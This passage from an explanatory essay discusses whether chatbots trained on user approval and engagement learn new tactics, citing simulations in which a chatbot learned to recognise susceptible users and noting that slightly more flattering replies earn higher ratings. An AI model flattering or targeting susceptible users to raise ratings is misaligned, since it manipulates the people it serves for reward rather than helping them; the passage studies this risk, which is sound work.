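There is less evidence that chatbots learn to explore within a conversation when their only reward is approval. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to recognise susceptible users during a conversation, but it may simply have reacted to what they said. To show that it was exploring, researchers would need to find that it chose its first reply partly for what the user's answer would reveal, even if that reply earned a lower immediate rating. Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulated recommender did learn to test its users first, but it had only three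 kinds of article to choose from.

### From checkable answers to engagement

A chatbot trained on engagement has some advantages over a model learning mathematics. Ratings and conversation length are graded, so they work more like the edit-based reward for the film quotation than like a correct-or-wrong check. Because a slightly more flattering reply can earn a slightly higher rating, training can move step by step towards behaviour that the base model almost never showed.

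The narrowing seen in mathematics could also occur in conversation. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Llama and Gemma models lost some single-step skills while their average performance improved. Wan and colleagues warn that ordinary training tends to settle on what suits most users. A chatbot might therefore stop using a style that only a minority enjoys, and later logs would contain little evidence that anyone had liked it.

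The largest difference is how much evidence one success provides. A single correct answer to a hard problem is usually worth reinforcing, but a single long conversation is weak evidence that a tactic worked, because users may keep talking out of boredom or stop because dinner is ready. A rare tactic therefore has to appear many times before its effect can be detected.

Noise in the reward does not always cancel out. Clay and colleagues studied training with completely random rewards. The answers a model gives most often also collect the most rewards by chance. They report that training this way on a narrow set of prompts can strengthen what the model already tends to do, while training on a broad set makes its output more random and damages its abilities. Engagement is not random, but the part unrelated to the chatbot's replies could have similar effects.

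Delay makes it harder to tell which replies deserve credit, because whether someone returns after 30 days may depend on hundreds of replies and many events outside the app. Companies can avoid the wait by training on a reward model's predictions, but this makes new tactics harder to discover. A program that checks answers judges unfamiliar solutions as reliably as familiar ones, whereas a reward model can misjudge unfamiliar replies, as Meta found with version 12 of its chatbot. Meta caught that mistake in an A/B test because the reward model had scored the new replies too highly, so they reached users. If a reward model scores an effective new tactic too low, training will discard it, and an A/B test cannot reveal the mistake because the tactic rarely reaches users.
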